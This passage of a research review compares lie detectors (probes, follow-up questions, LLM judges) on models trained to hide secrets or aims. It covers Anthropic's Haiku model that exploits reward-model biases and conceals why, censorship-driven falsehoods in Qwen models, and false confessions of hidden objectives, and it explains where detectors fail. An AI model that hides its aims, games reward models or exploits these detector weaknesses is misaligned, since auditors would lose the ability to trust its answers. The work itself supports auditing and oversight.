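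| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The exact size of each fall is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe the prompted figures as results for the same models, but their model-by-model results for the two original Qwens differ from those figures. On those two models, balanced accuracy is 0.95 and 0.84 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, 0.93 and 0.88 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated-questions detector. Measured from these results, the Did-You-Lie probe's fall is larger than in the table and the unrelated-questions detector's is smaller.

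The two probes ranked trained lies equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75, yet their balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65. Most of that difference probably comes from the thresholds. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold can achieve is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.75, this gives 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe was close to that limit, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe was barely better than guessing. This is only a rough guide, because the medians combine different models and real scores need not follow bell curves.

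An auditor with labelled answers about the secret could improve the Goldowsky-Dill probe by moving its threshold. But even at the best threshold, either probe would misclassify about a third of answers if half were lies. For the unrelated-questions detector, the same formula gives a limit of only 0.59, so a new threshold would hardly help. The Did-You-Lie probe's fixed follow-up question may have helped its threshold carry over.

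#### The effect of fine-tuning

A detector could fail on the gender models because fine-tuning changed how they lie, or because the detector can't detect lies about what a model knows about its user. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B the gender instructions in a system prompt, without fine-tuning it.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions detector failed here too, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. The probe's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.91 on trivia lies. Fine-tuning therefore can't be the main reason these two detectors failed on this secret. The Did-You-Lie probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its later drop in performance to fine-tuning.

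But fine-tuning also removed the instruction to deny knowing the gender. The prompted version still had that instruction in the conversation, and the Did-You-Lie probe was trained on lies told under instructions, so it may have partly detected the instruction. Kumar's probe apparently did this when it flagged correct answers given under deceptive prompts. The fine-tuned model's belief may also have been weaker, since it used the secret gender in only 60% of the indirect tasks. The comparison covers one of the study's three groups of secrets and one base model, so it does not show why the probe did worse on the other model organisms.

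#### The judge's advantage

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the model organisms, far above the other detectors, but the study's design favoured it. The researchers had trained the models to write their secrets into their reasoning and had discarded responses whose reasoning left them out, so the judge could often read an explicit statement of the belief that contradicted the answer.

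The judge's results on the prompted trivia lies give some idea of how it would do without written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write out their reasoning in this way, and at least 0.85 on all but one of the other models. A model that wanted to conceal an aim might also leave it out of its written reasoning.

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Nobody knows whether this holds for trained lies, because all 13 organisms come from two similar models. Cooney and colleagues also did not run the harder test of training models to evade the detectors.

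### A model with a trained aim

Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses five settings in which Claude models make false statements. In one, Anthropic tested probes on a Claude 3.5 Haiku model that had learned from synthetic documents about 52 fictional biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide why it did so. According to Cooney and colleagues, it also exploited biases left out of that training, which suggests a general aim of pleasing reward models more than a list of separate habits.

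Wang and colleagues asked this model about its motives and biases. An auditor would not have labelled answers from the test settings, so they did not train detectors on them. They trained their probes on other lies told under instruction or pressure, and report that the probes generalised poorly to the model's lies about its aim.

The failure is hard to attribute to the hidden aim, because the probes were already weak on ordinary Haiku. A probe with settings close to those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, had an AUROC of 0.696 on role-play lies. The original probe had scored 0.964 on Llama 3.3 70B. Reading only the last token raised the best score to 0.816. Adding a follow-up question about lying did not help overall on the instructed and pressured lies. Wang and colleagues stopped working on probes after these results, so more careful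 development might have produced better ones.

They are also unsure how well the model knows its own aim. The best evidence that it knows the aim is that researchers could get it to produce text suggesting this by writing the start of its answer or having it speak as a character other than the assistant. Fine-tuning it on unrelated examples of honesty also raised its share of honest answers to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. Since that training contained nothing about reward models, the model must already have had some of the information. Some of its remaining denials could still be sincere.

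Asking a model to check a transcript of its own answer for false statements worked better than probing. The average AUROC across the five settings was 0.82, or 0.88 when the researchers first fine-tuned the model for honesty. Scores were much lower in the hidden-aim setting than in the others. The models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies when acting as judges. A model that concealed its aim consistently might mislead the auditor both when answering and when judging its answers.

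### Falsehoods from censorship training

Chinese developers train models to censor politically sensitive subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used this censorship to test lie detectors on behaviour that researchers had not instilled. They asked Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 90 questions about 12 subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong.

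The models often gave false answers, but they had more knowledge than their answers usually showed. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model correctly stated 26% of the relevant facts, and 73% after fine-tuning on honesty examples unrelated to China. The falsehoods are about history rather than the model itself, so the study tests trained dishonesty without the added problem of self-knowledge.

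Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on the same true sentences, placed after an instruction to be either factual or false. They chose the layer and the wording of the instruction partly by trying them on ten censored questions, which gave the probes a small advantage that an auditor might not have. They compared the probes with two ways of questioning the model, both shown in the table. In the transcript method, they show the model its answer as if another model had written it. In the follow-up method, they ask the model directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements.

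| Method | Qwen3-32B, false answers flagged | Qwen3-32B, truthful answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B, false answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B, truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |
| Transcript | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Follow-up | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

The probe's balanced accuracy was 71% on the larger model and 83% on the smaller one, so it generalized to these falsehoods better than the Goldowsky-Dill probe did to the model organisms. Its threshold was less reliable. The researchers had set it to flag 1% of ordinary Alpaca responses, but the probe flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers about censored subjects. Perhaps the subject raised the scores, whether or not the answer was false. Hollinsworth and colleagues' near-perfect scores on similar questions were AUROCs, which would not reveal a misplaced threshold.

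When Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller model about its own answers, it reported inaccuracies or bias in 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its false ones. The 52% figure has a large margin of error, but an auditor still can't assume that such a report is accurate.

### When a model admits to an aim

Models also confess to hidden aims that they do not seem to have. Cooney and colleagues questioned ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to hide anything, and it falsely confessed on about 17% to 27% of the questions, depending on the topic. It confessed to 3 of 11 claims about deliberate underperformance. Animal welfare, optimism, invented citations and self-promotion had 40 questions each, and it confessed on 17.5% to 20% of them. On another 22 questions about hidden objectives and training, the researchers count four false confessions but list five.

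Some models make false confessions less often. The two original Qwens confessed on at most 2.5% of the questions about each of the same four habits, and Gemma 3 27B and two GPT-OSS models made no false confessions about underperformance. It is also debatable whether a few of Llama's confessions were false. Llama said that it aims to behave in whatever ways it thinks reward models rate highly, which is arguably a fair description of a model trained on such ratings.

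Llama's answers also depended on the wording. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one. Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama trained to exploit reward models, and it gave the same two answers. The trained version also falsely denied having been trained to exploit reward model biases and falsely claimed a secret objective to take over the world. So a "yes" to the "hidden objective" question did not help tell which of the two models had been given such an aim.

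#### What an admission is worth

How much an admission should change an auditor's mind depends on how often models without a hidden aim make one. Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden aim and that those models admit it 30% of the time. Both figures are assumptions. If models without such an aim falsely confess 20% of the time, roughly Llama's rate for the four habits, then

P(aim | admission) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.07.

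The admission raises the probability only from 5% to 7%. With the 2.5% rate of Qwen 3.6, it rises to 39%.

A probe helps only if it classifies true and false confessions as sincere at different rates. Suppose it classifies 80% of true confessions as sincere. If models know that their false confessions are false, the probe might classify only 30% of those as sincere. If models believe their false confessions, even a perfect belief probe would classify them as sincere, so the table uses 80% for them too. These rates are also assumptions, since none of the tests above measured how a probe classifies false confessions of hidden aims. The table gives the probability that the model has the aim.

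| False-confession rate | After an admission | Probe passes it; false confessions are lies | Probe passes it; false confessions are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 17% | 7% |
| 2.5% | 39% | 63% | 39% |

The Did-You-Lie probe is a poor choice for checking admissions. When a model answered honestly but then said it had lied, Cooney and colleagues removed the example from the training data. Every "yes" that remained followed a real lie, so the probe could have learned to treat "yes" as proof of lying. FIBS avoids this problem by including honest answers followed by false admissions.

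Asking a model repeatedly about its aims can also mislead an auditor. Wang and colleagues found that sampling four answers with an honesty prompt was about as useful for auditing their hidden-aim model as fine-tuning it for honesty, because one honest answer can be enough to expose the aim. But if a model without a hidden aim falsely confesses 20% of the time, and its answers are independent, at least one of four answers will be a false confession 59% of the time.

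A detailed admission is easier to check than a plain "yes". After honesty training and prompting, Anthropic's model sometimes named particular biases, including recommending chocolate in recipes even when it was inappropriate. An auditor can test that claim by asking the model for recipes, without knowing whether the model believes it.
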